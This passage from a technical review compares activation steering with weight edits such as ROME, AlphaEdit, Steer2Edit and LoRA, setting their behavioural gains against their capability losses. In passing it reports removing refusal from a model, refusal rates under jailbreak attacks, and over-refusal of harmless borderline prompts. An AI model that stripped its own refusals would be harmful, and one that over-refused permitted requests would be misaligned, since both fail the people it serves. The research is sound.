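Targeted edits avoid training on many examples and limit the damage by calculation. ROME changes one matrix W so that the key k, which stands for "Space Needle", returns a new value v that leads the model to say "Paris". Its edit has the same form as a rank-one LoRA edit:

ΔW = (v − Wk)uᵀ, with u·k = 1

For the key k, the edit adds the missing difference, v − Wk, to the output. For any other key k′, it adds that difference multiplied by u·k′, which is the spillover. ROME minimizes the average squared spillover over ordinary text by choosing u proportional to C⁻¹k, where C measures how large the keys usually are in each direction.

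Suppose k = (1, 1), and that in keys from ordinary text the first number has an average square of 4, the second has an average square of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. ROME's formula gives u = (0.2, 0.8), which puts more weight on the second number because it is typically smaller in ordinary keys. A simpler choice that ignores ordinary text would be u = (0.5, 0.5).

| Key | Share of the change with ROME | Share with the simpler choice |
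|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited fact | 100% | 100% |
| (2, 0), common in ordinary text | 40% | 100% |
| (0, 1), less common | 80% | 50% |

ROME protects common keys partly by disturbing rare ones more. An average over ordinary text can therefore look good even when the edit badly damages a few unusual facts.

MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once. It solves for all the edits together, balancing storage of the new values against preservation of the old associations, and spreads the change over several layers so that each matrix changes less.

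Researchers test the specificity of such edits on neighbouring facts. After editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, they ask it about other Seattle landmarks and count how often it still gives "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris". This detects edits that also change the model's answers about those landmarks. But like a multiple-choice benchmark, the test only compares the probabilities of given answers, so a badly damaged model can pass. It also doesn't cover arithmetic, fluency or attitudes, so it would not have detected the changes in attitude that Pope and colleagues found after ten ROME edits.

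### Damage from successive edits

A single edit may do little harm, but the changes accumulate as developers correct more facts. Suppose every edit shifts the output for an unrelated key by 1% of the output's length. After 100 edits, the total shift is about 10% if the individual shifts point in unrelated directions, because they partly cancel, but 100% if they all point the same way.

Su and Zhang cite a 2024 finding by Gupta and colleagues that a long series of edits causes gradual and then abrupt forgetting. Shrinking margins are one plausible explanation. A fact's margin can shrink for a long time before it crosses zero and the answer changes. If many facts have similar margins, the model loses them at about the same time. Tests after the first few edits would then give little warning, and developers would do better to track margins than to count wrong answers.

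Editing facts by fine-tuning carries the same risk. In some of their runs, Su and Zhang trained models on 256 false statements from CounterFact, the dataset introduced with ROME, and tracked 64 true facts about other subjects. They found that facts with the same margin could face different risks, because the training affected some of them less predictably than others. A large margin alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a fact will survive the next batch of edits.

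### AlphaEdit's constraint

AlphaEdit, a method that Fang and colleagues published in 2025, tries to stop the damage from building up by restricting what an edit can read. It collects the keys of knowledge that should stay the same as the columns of a matrix K₀. It then computes a projection P that removes every direction those keys use, so that PK₀ = 0. Multiplying an edit by P gives

(W + ΔWP)K₀ = WK₀

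The matrix now returns exactly the old values for every protected key, however large ΔW is. The directions that P keeps are called the null space. ROME only makes spillover small on average, whereas AlphaEdit reduces it to zero for the keys it protects.

For example, suppose the protected keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so P keeps only the third number. To edit the fact with the key (1, 1, 2), the method can use only the 2, so it sets u = (0, 0, 0.5). Both protected keys have zero spillover, but an unprotected key such as (0, 0, 4) gets twice the change meant for the edited fact.

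The example also shows why the guarantee weakens in practice. If later edits must preserve the new fact as well, they have no direction left to use. Real matrices have thousands of directions, but keys from ordinary text have at least a small component along nearly all of them. A strict null space would leave almost no room for editing, so the method must also allow edits along directions where the protected keys have very small components. Protection then becomes approximate, and small errors can accumulate again over many edits.

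AlphaEdit and weight orthogonalization both apply a projection, but on opposite sides of the matrix. Orthogonalization computes PW, which limits what the matrix can write on every input, while AlphaEdit computes ΔWP, which limits the inputs to which the edit responds. In principle, AlphaEdit's constraint suits the sycophancy problem better, because the developers want the chatbot to answer sums exactly as before. To use it, they would need a sample of keys that covers everything they want to keep, and a form of the edit that targets a behaviour instead of a fact.

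### Which figures can be compared with steering results

These studies measure cost differently from most steering papers, and some of the measures have no counterpart.

| Field | Usual measure of cost | Comparison with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Lost accuracy outside the training task | Possible for one benchmark with the same scoring |
| KL and forgetting | KL on prompts from the new task | Misleading, because steering papers mostly use harmless or neutral prompts |
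| Emergent misalignment | Share of coherent replies judged misaligned | Possible with the same questions, judge and thresholds |
| Fact editing | Accuracy on neighbouring facts | None for a behaviour such as sycophancy |

The KL figures are the easiest to misread because divergence on prompts from the new task includes the intended effect. A value of 0.1 nats could mean that the model was only lightly trained in one study and that it reached the limit on allowed damage in another.

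Accuracy losses are reported in the same unit, but the interventions that cause them often have different purposes. Chen and colleagues' 38.5-point loss is an average over several tests after a model had learned a new task, while Raj's ten-point loss on GSM8K came from changing how readily models showed behaviours they already had. Comparing these two losses would be little help in deciding whether it is safer to intervene on weights or activations. The comparison by Arditi and colleagues is more useful because they used ablation, activation addition and LoRA to remove refusal from the same model and measured the loss on the same kinds of text.

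## Experiments that test steering and weight changes side by side

Arditi and colleagues' three-way test covered one behaviour in one model. Several later studies also compare steering vectors with weight edits on the same models and tests. Weight edits do better in some of these studies and steering does better in others, and in several cases the researchers tuned one method more thoroughly or gave it more data.

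### A weight edit computed from a steering vector

Steer2Edit uses a steering vector to decide which parts of a model to edit, and it needs no training. An attention component has several heads that work in parallel, and an MLP has thousands of neurons. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that only a few of these heads and neurons govern a given behaviour, so adding a vector to the whole residual stream disturbs much that is unrelated to that behaviour.

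Each head or neuron has a matrix W that writes to the residual stream (for a neuron, a single column). Sun and colleagues compute a difference-of-means vector for the attention component and the MLP of every layer and scale it to length one, giving v̂. They then add to each W the edit

ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ

When the head or neuron receives an input h, the edit adds λ(k̂·h)v̂ to its output. The shift always lies along v̂, k̂ determines which inputs cause it, and λ sets its strength.

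The vector k̂ is Wᵀv̂, scaled to length one, so k̂·h is proportional to what the component already writes along v̂ for that input. The more a head writes along the refusal direction at a token, the larger the shift it gets there, and a head that writes nothing along that direction gets no shift.

The strength depends on g, the cosine similarity between v̂ and what the component writes for its average input. It is positive if the component usually promotes the behaviour and negative if it usually opposes it. The formula is

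λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0)/s

where t is a threshold and s scales all the edits. Suppose both are 0.2:

| Head | g | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Usually promotes refusal | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hardly related to refusal | 0.1 | 0 |
| Usually opposes refusal | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The edit amplifies the first head, leaves the second unchanged and weakens the third. When Sun and colleagues edited models to refuse more, the edits mostly changed a few attention heads in later layers. Shortening a model's reasoning required changes to many MLP neurons throughout the network.

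Substituting the definition of k̂ into the edit gives

W′ = W + a v̂v̂ᵀW, with a = λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖

where ‖Wᵀv̂‖ is the length of Wᵀv̂. This has the same form as the partial edits of Glass and colleagues, but with a separate strength for every head and neuron. A hook could do exactly the same thing by rescaling what each component writes along v̂ before it joins the stream. When Steer2Edit beats activation addition, the reason may therefore be that it rescales selected outputs instead of adding a constant, and not that it changes the weights.

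### Gains over steering at equal accuracy

Sun and colleagues made Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B refuse more jailbreak attacks, and made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B prefer true answers to false ones on TruthfulQA. They also shortened the reasoning of Qwen3 4B Thinking and OpenMath-Nemotron 7B. To measure the effect on other capabilities, they used average accuracy on unrelated tests, including GSM8K and a multiple-choice test of programming knowledge.

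Steer2Edit compares its weight edits with three activation steering methods. RepEngineering adds a vector to the output of every attention and MLP component. Contrastive activation addition, from Panickssery and colleagues, adds one vector at a single layer. ODESteer also acts at a single layer but adapts the change to the activation. Varying the strength of each steering method gave a curve of behavioural effect against accuracy. At equal accuracy, Steer2Edit beat the best steering method by an average of 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in reasoning length. The first two figures appear to be percentage points.

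Two methods can have the same accuracy as each other and still differ from the original model. The next table gives safety results for Llama 2 7B and two other models, one of which, Qwen2.5-VL, also accepts images.

| Model | Intervention | Attacks refused | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 66.6% | 51.8% |
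| Llama 2 70B | Steering, coefficient 1.0 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Steering, coefficient 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | Steer2Edit | 97.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | None | 73.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Steering, coefficient 0.5 | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Steer2Edit | 98.2% | 76.0% |

The Qwen result is the clearest, because steering and editing left the model with the same accuracy and the edited model's refusal rate on attacks was 12.8 points higher. In Llama 2 70B, the edit reduced accuracy by 16 points. A steering vector with a coefficient of 1.0 reduced it by less than four points but was much less effective. The comparison includes only one edit for this model, so it does not show what a weaker edit would achieve for developers who could not accept a 16-point loss.

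Which method did more harm also depended on the skill being tested, which average accuracy does not show. The edit lowered the 70B model's GSM8K score from 48.3% to 26.9%, while steering at 1.5 lowered it to 37.6%. On the programming test, the model scored lower with steering than with the edit.

A separate test measured how often the models refused about 1,000 borderline but harmless prompts. The original Llama 2 7B refused 60.1% of them. Steer2Edit raised this to 66.4%, and steering with a coefficient of 0.5 raised it to 65.8%. At these similar over-refusal rates, the edited model refused 88.1% of attacks and the steered model refused 60.5%. The 0.6-point difference in over-refusal is too small to explain that gap.

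### Whether the hooks had a fair chance

Sun and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition at a fixed layer one third of the way through the model, which is layer 10 in Llama 2 7B. Panickssery and colleagues used layer 13 in their dessert example, and Raj searched for the best layer for each behaviour. A search might have improved Sun and colleagues' results for contrastive activation addition, but the choice of layer would not explain the whole gap, because RepEngineering acted at every layer and also did worse than the weight edits.

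The edits were tuned much more than the single-layer vector. Steer2Edit has three settings: an editing budget for attention, another for the MLPs, and a balance between making few edits and making small ones. Sun and colleagues tried 125 combinations in a coarse search and, for Llama 2 7B, another 125 in a finer one. They discarded any that failed a quick check on 20 short prompts and ranked the rest by the target behaviour on held-out data. The single-layer vector had only its coefficient to adjust. Trying more combinations makes finding a favourable trade-off more likely.

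On Mistral, contrastive activation addition came close to Steer2Edit even with its layer fixed, but only in the safety test and only for some combinations of attack and accuracy benchmark. Still, this suggests that most of the average safety gain came from Llama, and that the ranking of the methods depends on the model.

Comparing two weight edits gives more evidence about the cause. In one, Sun and colleagues replaced k̂ with the component's average input and kept the rest of the formula the same, so the edit acted on nearly every input instead of only the relevant ones.

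| Model and aim | Selective edit: effect | Selective edit: accuracy | Unselective edit: effect | Unselective edit: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, safety | 88.2% | 28.0% | 87.9% | 21.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety | 73.2% | 40.2% | 77.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, truthfulness | 57.0% | 44.4% | 55.8% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, truthfulness | 53.1% | 62.7% | 50.4% | 25.3% |

In Llama 3 8B, the unselective edit lowered accuracy by 37 points more than the selective edit and was slightly less effective. Both edits are stored in the weights, so the difference must come from which inputs they act on. In Gemma, the two edits had nearly the same results. Another variant dropped the threshold and edited every component, which reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy to zero.

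If selectivity is what matters, selective hooks should also do well. Sun and colleagues tested two such hooks, ITI and AUSteer, on Llama 2 7B. ITI adds a vector to the outputs of chosen attention heads, while AUSteer multiplies chosen units of the activations by a constant. For each hook, they reported the safest setting and one with a better balance.

| Method | Attacks refused | Average accuracy |
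|---|---|---|
| ITI, safest | 81.8% | 9.0% |
| ITI, balanced | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| AUSteer, safest | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| AUSteer, balanced | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

The balanced AUSteer setting had a refusal rate on attacks 11 points lower than Steer2Edit's, but its accuracy was about two points higher. Most developers who wanted a safer model would probably prefer Steer2Edit. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, each method chose its own components, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of steering activations rather than editing weights. Adding a constant vector to the outputs of the heads that Steer2Edit selected would come closer to isolating it.

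### Fine-tuning and AlphaEdit on the same tests

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the models, either in full or with a rank-one LoRA edit. Full fine-tuning made the models refuse more attacks, but it often made them, especially Mistral, refuse ordinary requests too, and accuracy fell sharply. When the goal was to shorten reasoning, full fine-tuning had about the same trade-off as steering. Rank-one LoRA had almost no effect on any of the three behaviours.

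These results are a poor guide to the side effects of fine-tuning. For safety, the fine-tuning examples were all refusals of harmful requests, so they didn't train the models to keep answering harmless ones. The steering vectors, and the edits computed from them, were also based on helpful replies to harmless questions. The weak LoRA result may be due to too little training or too low a learning rate. Domingues and colleagues note that a single rank-one LoRA edit can cause emergent misalignment, so rank alone can't explain the result.

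AlphaEdit had even less effect. Sun and colleagues adapted it from editing facts to editing behaviour by protecting the keys that arise on harmless prompts. They edited one MLP matrix so that harmful prompts would produce the outputs typical of refusals. In Llama 2 7B, the share of attacks refused rose from 49.9% to 50.3%, and accuracy fell from 35.5% to 35.0%. A truthfulness edit of Llama 3 8B had no useful effect either.

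They conclude that the null-space constraint is too restrictive for changing behaviour. That may be right, because a harmful request shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with harmless ones, and protecting the keys they share leaves the edit little room to change the weights. But AlphaEdit changed a single matrix, while Steer2Edit could change heads and neurons in every layer. Running the same one-matrix edit without the constraint would show whether AlphaEdit was limited by the constraint or by editing only one matrix.

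A cautious hook can fail in the same way. Sun and colleagues used Qwen3 4B Thinking to retest the method from *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, which chooses its coefficient to keep KL divergence under a bound. With the bound at 0.001, the average solution on a set of competition problems went from 6,675 tokens to 6,715, while Steer2Edit reduced it to about 4,045. When a hook or an edit doesn't have its intended effect, a small loss of capability isn't evidence that the method has few side effects.

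### One vector, used after training or during it

Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025. These allow a closer comparison because the same vector can be used for both kinds of intervention. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. It computes a difference-of-means vector for the trait and selects the layer where steering works best. If training data might induce the trait, developers can fine-tune first and then subtract the vector with a hook. They can also use preventative steering, which Tang and colleagues audited, by adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it at the end.

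The researchers reported that preventative steering caused little or no loss on MMLU, but a reader objected that they had seen worse results. When the reader trained a model on data that induced an "evil" trait, steering with a coefficient of 1.0 cut the trait score by less than half, from about 90% to about 50%. MMLU still fell by a non-negligible amount, about eight points, from about 58% to about 50%.

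One of the researchers gave further figures on whether preventative steering would do harm when the training data were harmless. They had trained a model on correct medical answers while adding the evil vector at a coefficient of 3.0.

| Model | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuned without the vector | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuned with the vector | 72.3% |

The rate of medical mistakes also fell from 12% to 4% in both fine-tuned models. The vector did no visible harm here and may have prevented some forgetting. But the researcher called the experiment preliminary, and it doesn't explain the fall from 58% to 50%, which happened on data chosen to induce the trait.

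The best comparison of the two uses comes from *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, which Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi published in September 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, each phrased in 20 ways. This raised the model's accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it more likely to make up answers. They then tried both uses of a hallucination vector, raising the coefficient each time until the hallucination score returned to its original level, about 20 out of 100.

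| Method | Coefficient needed | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0 | 93% |
| Hook after fine-tuning | 2.0 | 37% |
| Vector added during fine-tuning | 1.25 | 79% |

This comparison is at matched effect, and a 42-point gap on 1,000 facts is far larger than sampling error. The hook also lowered MMLU substantially, while adding the vector during training left it intact. A likely reason is that the model processes new facts and invented ones similarly, since neither appeared in its original training, so subtracting the hallucination vector afterwards suppresses both. If the vector is present during training, it already makes the model more likely to state unfamiliar things, so the weights only need to store the facts.

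The result covers one model and one trait, and the hook acted on every layer. A hook at one layer, or one with a gate, might have preserved more of the new facts. Preventative steering also has to happen during training, so the developers of the sycophantic chatbot could not use it to fix the model they have already released without training it again.

Tang and colleagues also ran both methods but could not match their effects. Training on examples of sycophancy or hallucination had raised trait expression to between 89% and 100%. Adding the vector during training left it between 27.9% and 94.6%, even at a coefficient of 3. They applied steering to the original models, which showed the traits only 4% to 34% of the time, and brought expression below 6%. Coherence stayed at or above 89% except when they steered Llama 3.1 8B against hallucination, where it fell to 40%.

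The hook therefore had an easier starting point, and only the models trained with the vector were tested on MMLU and safety. Tang and colleagues steered one layer, whereas the follow-up experiments steered every layer. This may explain why preventative steering removed so much less of the trait in Tang and colleagues' tests. Their MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the coefficient rose, so they did not reproduce the eight-point loss, but they also did not test the evil vector.

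### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) created AxBench to compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same scale. The task is to work a concept, such as terms related to apple trees, into replies to unrelated instructions. For each concept, the researchers choose the best strength on five instructions and score the method on five others. The score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of effect, relevance and fluency.

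The following scores are for the 500 concepts drawn from layer 20 of each model. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 are hooks trained on examples. ReFT-r1 learns a single vector, while LoReFT learns a more flexible change to the prompt's activations.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Input | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | Weights | 0.714 | Not reported |
| LoRA | Weights | 0.641 | 0.602 |
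| LoReFT | Activations | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | Activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations | 0.151 | 0.191 |

In AxBench, the trained hook LoReFT beat LoRA in both models, and the widest gaps were between trained and untrained hooks, although the benchmark became known for steering's poor results against prompts and fine-tuning. Its combined score also doesn't show developers how much a method reduces a model's capabilities or what side effects it has. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) later reported that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, so even the bottom of the ranking depends on how researchers run the test.

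Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, removed one source of unfairness by training a steering vector, LoRA and LoReFT with the same objective, RePS. RePS uses pairs of replies, one with the target concept and one without. Training makes the reply with the concept more probable than the other when the intervention is on, and less probable when the intervention is reversed. Each method had the same number of tuning runs, 72 for the Gemma 2 models and 168 for the larger Gemma 3 models.

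| Model and source of concepts | Prompt | Vector | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.631 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.633 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.950 | 0.651 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.982 | 0.436 |

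LoRA did better than the steering vector in the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. In the four comparisons on larger models, the vector did much better in three and about as well as LoRA in the fourth. Researchers who tested only Gemma 2 2B would have concluded that editing the weights works better, but they would have concluded the opposite if they had tested only Gemma 3.

Size may not be the cause. LoRA and LoReFT have more parameters and act at four layers, so they may need more tuning than a single vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues say a more exhaustive search might show what these two methods can achieve. The Gemma 3 scores also come from a smaller set of 100 concepts and replies up to six times as long, so they aren't comparable with the Gemma 2 scores.

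### Hooks that imitate a prompt

In the larger models, prompts beat every other method in the tables above. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, therefore trained hooks to copy what a prompt does. They compared a model's activations with and without an instruction to show some trait. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, unlike a vector with a fixed coefficient. Their method A-PSR therefore learns a direction z for every layer and a strength for each token:

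x′ = x + α max(w·x + b, 0)z

where w and b are learned too. Training makes the resulting activations match those of the prompted model.

On the layer-20 concepts, A-PSR scored 0.871 with Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 with Gemma 2 9B, both higher than prompting and every LoRA result in the tables above. However, the LoRA scores came from earlier papers, so nobody retuned LoRA for this comparison. A-PSR beat prompting because its replies expressed the concept more strongly, but the 2B model's replies also became noticeably less relevant. Yang and colleagues' tests of A-PSR confirm that a method can score high on AxBench and still have large side effects.

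Heyman and Vandeputte also compared methods at equal coherence, which separates a method's effect from the loss of coherence it causes better than a combined score does. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinated replies, and adjusted each coefficient until the text was as coherent as that of a prompted model. At that level, a difference-of-means vector at one layer reached an average trait score of 30.2 out of 100, A-PSR reached 96.4 and the prompt 95.7. Because the two steering methods differed by 66 points at equal coherence, a study that compares steering with fine-tuning can find either one better, depending on which steering method it uses.

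When both are trained carefully, activation steering and weight edits can perform almost equally well. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a shift adapter (a counterpart to a steering vector) and a rank-8 LoRA edit for each of 500 AxBench concepts on Gemma 2 2B. It chose each concept's learning rate using only the other 499 concepts. The shift adapter's steering score came within 6% of LoRA's. Adila and colleagues similarly found that their input-dependent hook nearly matched full fine-tuning.

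### Comparisons with few training examples

Steering often does well against LoRA when examples are scarce. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, tested this on 11 tasks, including translation, refusal and writing code in C++, with four models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their method, CLAS, takes a steering direction d from a probe and learns how strongly to apply it:

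x′ = x + (c·x + c₀)d

It did better than a fixed coefficient in nearly every case, and matched or beat both LoRA and a trained hook from the ReFT family.

In this experiment, a rank-one LoRA edit works much like CLAS, since both push along one direction by an amount that depends on the activation. They differ mainly in their data. For most tasks, CLAS got its direction from 200 labelled prompts and then learned its strengths from 10 example replies, while LoRA learned everything from the 10 replies. Labelling prompts takes much less work than writing replies, so the comparison is fair for developers who have plenty of labels, but it doesn't show that activations are a better place to intervene than weights.

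*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) also compared costs, using TruthfulQA and Llama 3.1 8B. Its method, SKOP, steers the queries that attention uses to look up earlier tokens, after a projection meant to limit the disturbance. SKOP made the model more truthful than LoRA did at every number of examples tested. With more examples, LoRA's scores fell further on four tests of general usefulness, while SKOP's stayed close to the original model's.

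One would expect that pattern if more examples mean more training steps for LoRA but only a cleaner average for a steering vector. Training LoRA for fewer steps or at a lower learning rate might have preserved more usefulness but produced less truthfulness. The comparison supports SKOP for small sets of contrasting examples, the usual situation in steering, but provides little evidence about what would work best for a developer with thousands of good replies to train on.

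The kind of training may matter as well as the amount. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) tested whether steering vectors and LoRA edits with the same number of parameters could reproduce the effects of earlier reinforcement learning in image and video generation models. The two methods did equally well, within the margin of error, on three models. On a fourth, Wan2.1, the vectors recovered 111.9% of the gain from reinforcement learning, while LoRA recovered 69.7%.

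The ranking changed when the methods were used to reproduce supervised fine-tuning that had taught an image model to draw a particular person or object. Steering vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the fine-tuning gain for six fictional people, and a LoRA edit of the same size recovered more. This fits Bas and Novak's finding that steering vectors can't supply knowledge a language model lacks. The image experiments measured only how much of the intended change each method reproduced, so they don't show which had smaller side effects.

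## Why studies disagree about which method costs less

Two research teams can both measure correctly and still rank steering and weight editing in opposite orders. Suppose the chatbot's developers try a steering vector at three strengths and one weight edit made by fine-tuning, and record how much each reduces sycophancy and accuracy. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Intervention | Behavioural gain | MMLU loss | GSM8K loss |
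|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, weak | 10 | 0.5 | Not tested |
| Steering, medium | 20 | 2 | Not tested |
| Steering, strong | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| Edit | 30 | 4 | 9 |

A team that tested only the weakest steering would report that steering lowers MMLU scores by half a point and the edit lowers them by four. When both methods produce the same gain, steering lowers MMLU scores by six points and the edit still lowers them by four, so the edit looks less harmful. The ranking reverses again on GSM8K, where steering lowers scores by five points and the edit by nine.

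Even when the loss is divided by the gain, which method does better depends on the steering strength. Steering loses 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 points per point of gain as it gets stronger, while the edit loses 0.13. Steering therefore has the lower ratio at its two weaker settings but not at its strongest, because its loss grows faster than its gain.

### Unequal strength

Testing each method at the strength that steers best can produce the same problem, because a method with a much weaker peak effect has its loss of usefulness measured at that smaller effect. *Don't Lose Focus* used this procedure, choosing the best steering strength for each method and reusing it in the usefulness tests. SKOP kept over 95% of the effect of the same steering without its projection and limited the loss of usefulness to under 10%. That comparison is fair because the two effects are nearly equal.

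Using equal coefficients doesn't solve this, because vectors differ in length. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) warns that one vector can seem to steer better than another merely because it is longer, and rescales its vectors to a common length. Rescaling helps when comparing vectors within one model, but not across models. Bhandari and Wade scaled all their vectors to length one and steered four models towards longer or shorter reasoning. The table shows how strongly they could steer each model before its replies began to fail.

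| Model | Average activation length | Usable coefficients | Relative strength at the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | 0.64 and 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 267.1 | −40 to 40 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 403.3 | −200 to 200 | 0.50 |

A steering coefficient of 10 is well past the limit in Mistral, but in Gemma it is a fortieth of an activation's length. Measuring strength relative to activation length narrows the differences, though the limits still vary more than fivefold. The behavioural effect is the only scale that suits every model and method.

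### Different measures of cost

The composite cost in SteerScope, Yang and colleagues' test suite, is the average of eleven changes, each expressed as a share of the measure's range. A composite of 0.10 can mean that all eleven measures got ten points worse, or that two got 55 points worse and nine stayed the same. Improvements also offset losses. A model that answers every request with nonsense may comply with fewer harmful requests, which counts as an improvement in the composite.

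Yang and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each measure, and the rankings agreed only partly in Gemma 2 2B and more closely in Gemma 2 9B. The main exception was the ranking on needless refusals, which had a weak or negative correlation with most of the others. A team that cared mainly about refusals could therefore rank the methods very differently from a team that cared about mathematics.

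They also tested whether their main result depended on weighting all eleven measures equally by drawing a million random sets of weights. For each set, they checked whether any other method had both a stronger effect and a lower cost than a well-written prompt. No method did when the weights were nearly equal. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, some method beat the prompt in 11% of draws for the smaller model and 8% for the larger. The result therefore holds for developers who care about many measures, but a paper that reports only one or two could contradict it without misreporting anything.

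An average across tasks can hide differences in which method does more harm to each task. In the largest model that Sun and colleagues edited, the edit harmed arithmetic more than strong steering did, but harmed programming less.

### Unequal tuning effort

Yang and colleagues tried most steering methods at 14 strengths, but LoRA and full fine-tuning at only one. The next table compares LoRA with S-PSR, the single-layer version of A-PSR, on English prompts. All three ratings run from 0 to 2.

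| Model | Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | S-PSR | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | S-PSR | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

In the smaller model, LoRA had a stronger effect and did less damage. In the larger model, S-PSR had the stronger effect but did more damage, so the figures don't show which method does less damage for the same effect. Multiplying the LoRA edit by 1.5 might have settled the question.

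The choice of layer may have contributed too. Yang and colleagues steered both models at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through Gemma 2 2B but 48% of the way through the larger model. Raj's search in four other models never selected a layer more than about 70% of the way through, so layer 20 may have been too late a layer for S-PSR in Gemma 2 2B.

The amount of data can also reverse a ranking. With 144 labelled replies per concept, LoRA raised the combined score of Gemma 2 9B by 0.69 and a difference-of-means vector raised it by 0.35. In a separate test with 24 labelled replies, LoRA raised it by 0.09 and the vector by 0.21. The two tests generated replies differently, so the exact size of each method's drop means little, but LoRA went from first to second. The kind of data matters too, as in the dispute over preventative steering.

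Unequal tuning can favour either method. Sun and colleagues tried up to 250 combinations of settings for their weight edit but varied only the coefficient for the single-layer vector.

### Choosing and testing on the same questions

Picking the best of many settings also makes a method look better by chance. Suppose a steering vector has the same true accuracy at 14 strengths, and an edit has that accuracy at its only setting. If the measurement errors are independent, the best of the 14 scores will be 1.7 standard errors too high on average. With a standard error of 1.2 points, steering would appear two points better than the edit. The true bias is usually smaller, because all 14 settings are tested on the same questions and share much of the error.

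New questions remove this advantage. Of the 24 steered settings that Raj selected under a one-point budget, only nine stayed within it on retesting.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose one coefficient per method using the same prompts they evaluated on. Their averages cover thousands of replies, so the resulting bias is probably small. It also favours steering, since the prompt had no coefficient to tune, yet steering still failed to beat the prompt on effect and composite cost together.

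### Different operations mistaken for different locations

Arditi and colleagues found that adding a refusal vector raised the loss on models' own replies about 13 times as much as ablating the direction did. A team that ran the addition as a hook and stored the ablation in the weights could conclude that weight editing does far less damage than steering. A team that stored the addition as a bias and ran the ablation as a hook could conclude the opposite. Both teams would have measured the difference between addition and ablation, not the difference between using a hook and editing the weights.

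Glass and colleagues avoid this confusion by defining the operation (adding an offset, projecting a direction out or amplifying it) before explaining whether it can be built into the weights. Fine-tuned edits also need a clear definition of the operation. If a LoRA edit outperforms the steering vector that Kunda and colleagues would derive from it, part of the gap arises because the edit's effect depends on the input, while the vector is fixed.

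### Hooks applied to different tokens

A weight edit acts on every token, but many hooks don't. Luo and colleagues steer only the tokens after the prompt. In SteerScope, the trained hook LoReFT changes a few positions at the beginning and end of the prompt, while ReFT-r1 adds its vector at every position except the start marker.

Multiple-choice tests can understate the damage from a hook that steers only the last token. Bhandari and Wade found no loss on MMLU when they steered the last token, but scores collapsed when they steered every token. If the strong vector in the invented example acted only on the last token of each MMLU question, its six-point loss might disappear. Steering would then look less damaging than the edit at equal gain, although users who asked for long answers would see the same damage as before.

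### Small samples

Chance alone can reverse a ranking. In the invented example, steering loses two more points on MMLU than the edit at equal gain. Suppose that is the true difference, and that on 7% of questions, only one of the two models is right. With 200 questions, the measured difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the methods would come out in the wrong order in about one study in seven. With 1,500 questions, that would happen in fewer than one in 500 studies.

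### Matching the effect before comparing costs

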